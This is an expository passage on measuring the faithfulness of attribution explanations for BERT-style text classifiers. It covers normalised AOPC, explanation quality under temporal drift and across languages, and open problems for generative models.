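A perfectly faithful explanation can receive a poor score simply because a model uses many words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrated this with the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), a common way to average comprehensiveness or sufficiency. In their version, the analyst removes tokens in ranked order, one at a time, until none are left, and averages the resulting drops:

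AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens in the ranking) ]

Here f is the model's output and N is the number of tokens. Comprehensiveness removes tokens starting with the highest-scoring one, and higher values are better. Their version of sufficiency starts with the lowest-scoring one, and lower values are better.

The test used two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. Each input's contribution therefore equals its weight, so the correct ranking is known.

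| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Comprehensiveness of the correct ranking | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average for a random ranking | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.50 | 0.35 |

For the first model, removing the inputs in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90 because most of its output depends on one input. Neither of the earlier corrections removes this difference. Dividing by the drop from removing all the inputs changes nothing, because that drop is 1 for both models. Subtracting the score of a random ranking leaves 0.125 and 0.275, although both explanations are perfect.

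*Normalised AOPC* instead compares a ranking with the best and worst possible rankings for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The correct ranking now scores 1 for both models, and a random ranking averages 0.5 for both. Normalisation also corrects for some effects of words acting together. In another example by Edin and colleagues, two models use the same weights but combine pairs of inputs differently. In the first, either input in a pair is enough, and AOPC can range from 0.325 to 0.6. The second needs both inputs, and its AOPC can range from 0.65 to 0.925. Without normalisation, even the worst ranking for the second model would score higher than the best ranking for the first.

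The limits vary in real models too. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the highest possible AOPC was typically about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues tested twelve models and eight attribution methods, and found that normalisation often changed which models appeared most faithful but seldom changed the order of the methods for a given model.

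Their criticism therefore applies directly to the comparison between REGEX and ordinary training. They list that study, along with those by Chrysostomou and Aletras and by Hase and colleagues, among eleven that may have drawn misleading conclusions. The finding that scaled attention beat the other methods for each BERT classifier is more reliable, because it compares methods on the same model and text.

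Comparisons between domains are less secure because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the text, even when the classifier is the same. Scaled attention's larger margin on IMDB could mean that the SST classifier relied on a smaller share of the words in those reviews. Normalising each review's score would address this, but finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search must try every possible order, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising ones. With five orders kept at each step, beam search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and it would need about 113 million model calls for the average clinical-trial report of 4,761 tokens. One news dataset needed 1,000 orders at each step to give stable results.

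Normalisation does not solve the problem of incomplete text. If a classifier behaves erratically when words are missing, the limits will partly reflect that behaviour.

Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, which were out-of-domain for both models, the best attribution method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT but only 0.44 for RoBERTa, though both were fine-tuned on IMDB. A method that works well for one model on new text can therefore work much less well for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's computation fits the methods' assumptions less well, but they have not confirmed this.

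### Text from later years

Language also changes over time within a domain. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on older text and explained its predictions on text from the same period and from two later periods. Their six datasets covered news topics, fact-checking and reviews. For Yelp, the training reviews dated from 2005 to 2018, and the later test sets covered 2019 to 2020 and 2021 to January 2022.

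They found no consistent pattern, although they had expected faithfulness to fall as accuracy fell. On the news dataset and both Amazon datasets, accuracy declined over time. Sufficiency declined with it only for input times gradient on the news and for the two attention methods on the Amazon reviews. Scaled attention again had the most dependable scores. In every period on Yelp, both its sufficiency and comprehensiveness were more than 2.16 times the random score.

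LIME did no better than random scores, although it had done well in the tests by DeYoung and colleagues. A method that does well in one set-up may therefore not do well in another, even when both use BERT.

Whether faithfulness appears to rise or fall in a new domain can depend on whether researchers subtract the random score or divide by it. Zhao and colleagues divided by it. In the earlier study, for the classifier trained on music reviews, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose from 0.32 on music reviews to 0.46 on pantry reviews, while that of random scores rose from 0.13 to 0.21. The margin grew from 0.19 to 0.25, but the ratio fell from about 2.5 to 2.2. Reporting the method's score with the random score lets readers calculate both the margin and the ratio.

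In the older fact-checking texts, scaled attention often selected "web", "site" and "published", while in the latest it selected "video", "social" and "post". The explanations could follow the new vocabulary because the method recalculates its scores for each text.

FRESH's results seemed to contradict the sufficiency scores. On the news dataset, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was below random and input times gradient's was above it, yet FRESH was more accurate with the words DeepLIFT chose. Zhao and colleagues then trained FRESH to reproduce the original classifier's predictions. On the later Yelp reviews, it matched them about 80 per cent of the time with DeepLIFT's words and 55 per cent with input times gradient's. They concluded that sufficiency cannot be trusted, even on text from the training period.

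The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The accuracy of FRESH's new classifier shows how much information about the prediction the selected words contain. Sufficiency measures how the original classifier, which was not trained on fragments, responds to the same words. A rationale could therefore contain enough information for the new classifier to predict accurately and still score poorly on sufficiency. The disagreement is still a good reason not to use sufficiency to choose words for FRESH. Chrysostomou and Aletras found the same problem across domains, where correlations between sufficiency and FRESH's accuracy ranged from −0.67 to 0.97.

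### Other languages

In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) compared models pretrained on a single language with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They fine-tuned every model on text in the language being tested, so the study does not show how faithful explanations are when a model learns a task in English and then makes predictions in French.

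The models had similar accuracy, but their explanations differed in faithfulness. In French, average comprehensiveness was 1.51 times the random score for the single-language RoBERTa model and only 1.06 times for XLM-R. In Chinese, XLM-R's average equaled the random score. mBERT's explanations, by contrast, were more faithful than those of the single-language BERT, scoring 1.26 times random in French compared with 1.06.

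Zhao and Aletras conclude that larger multilingual models tend to have less faithful explanations. The evidence that size is responsible is weak, because they tested only two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, which also differ in training data and vocabulary. Zhao and Aletras also found larger differences in faithfulness where the multilingual model split words into more pieces. If a word's contribution is spread over several tokens, removing only some of them may have little effect.

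The differences mostly vanished with "soft" versions of the measures, which weaken each token in proportion to its score instead of keeping or removing it completely. For French, soft comprehensiveness was 1.095 times the random baseline for RoBERTa and 1.099 times for XLM-R. The apparent effect of the model therefore depends on how the test alters the text, and neither version alone can establish the true difference.

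Zhao and Aletras describe a different test, which Zaman and Belinkov proposed in 2022. It gives a multilingual model two sentences with the same meaning in different languages, and counts the explanations as unfaithful if they differ while the outputs are similar. The test doesn't require deleting words, but it assumes that the model reaches similar outputs in similar ways. Karne's experiment with Serbian is a reason to doubt that assumption, so two different explanations could both be accurate.

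### Generative models

All the experiments above concern classifiers. Generative models are harder to test on a new domain because their pretraining corpora usually cover many kinds of text and may not be public. A large generative model may, for example, have been trained on thousands of clinical-trial reports.

Text written after pretraining ended is easier to identify as new, but it may be too similar to the pretraining text to be a demanding test, as with the newer web pages that Lim and colleagues used.

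The random baseline also has to follow the attribution contract, so if only prompt tokens may receive credit, the random ranking should cover only those tokens. Nguyen's comparison with random removal shows that such tests are possible, but it used short factual answers. Repeating it on trial reports would require new prompts and outputs.
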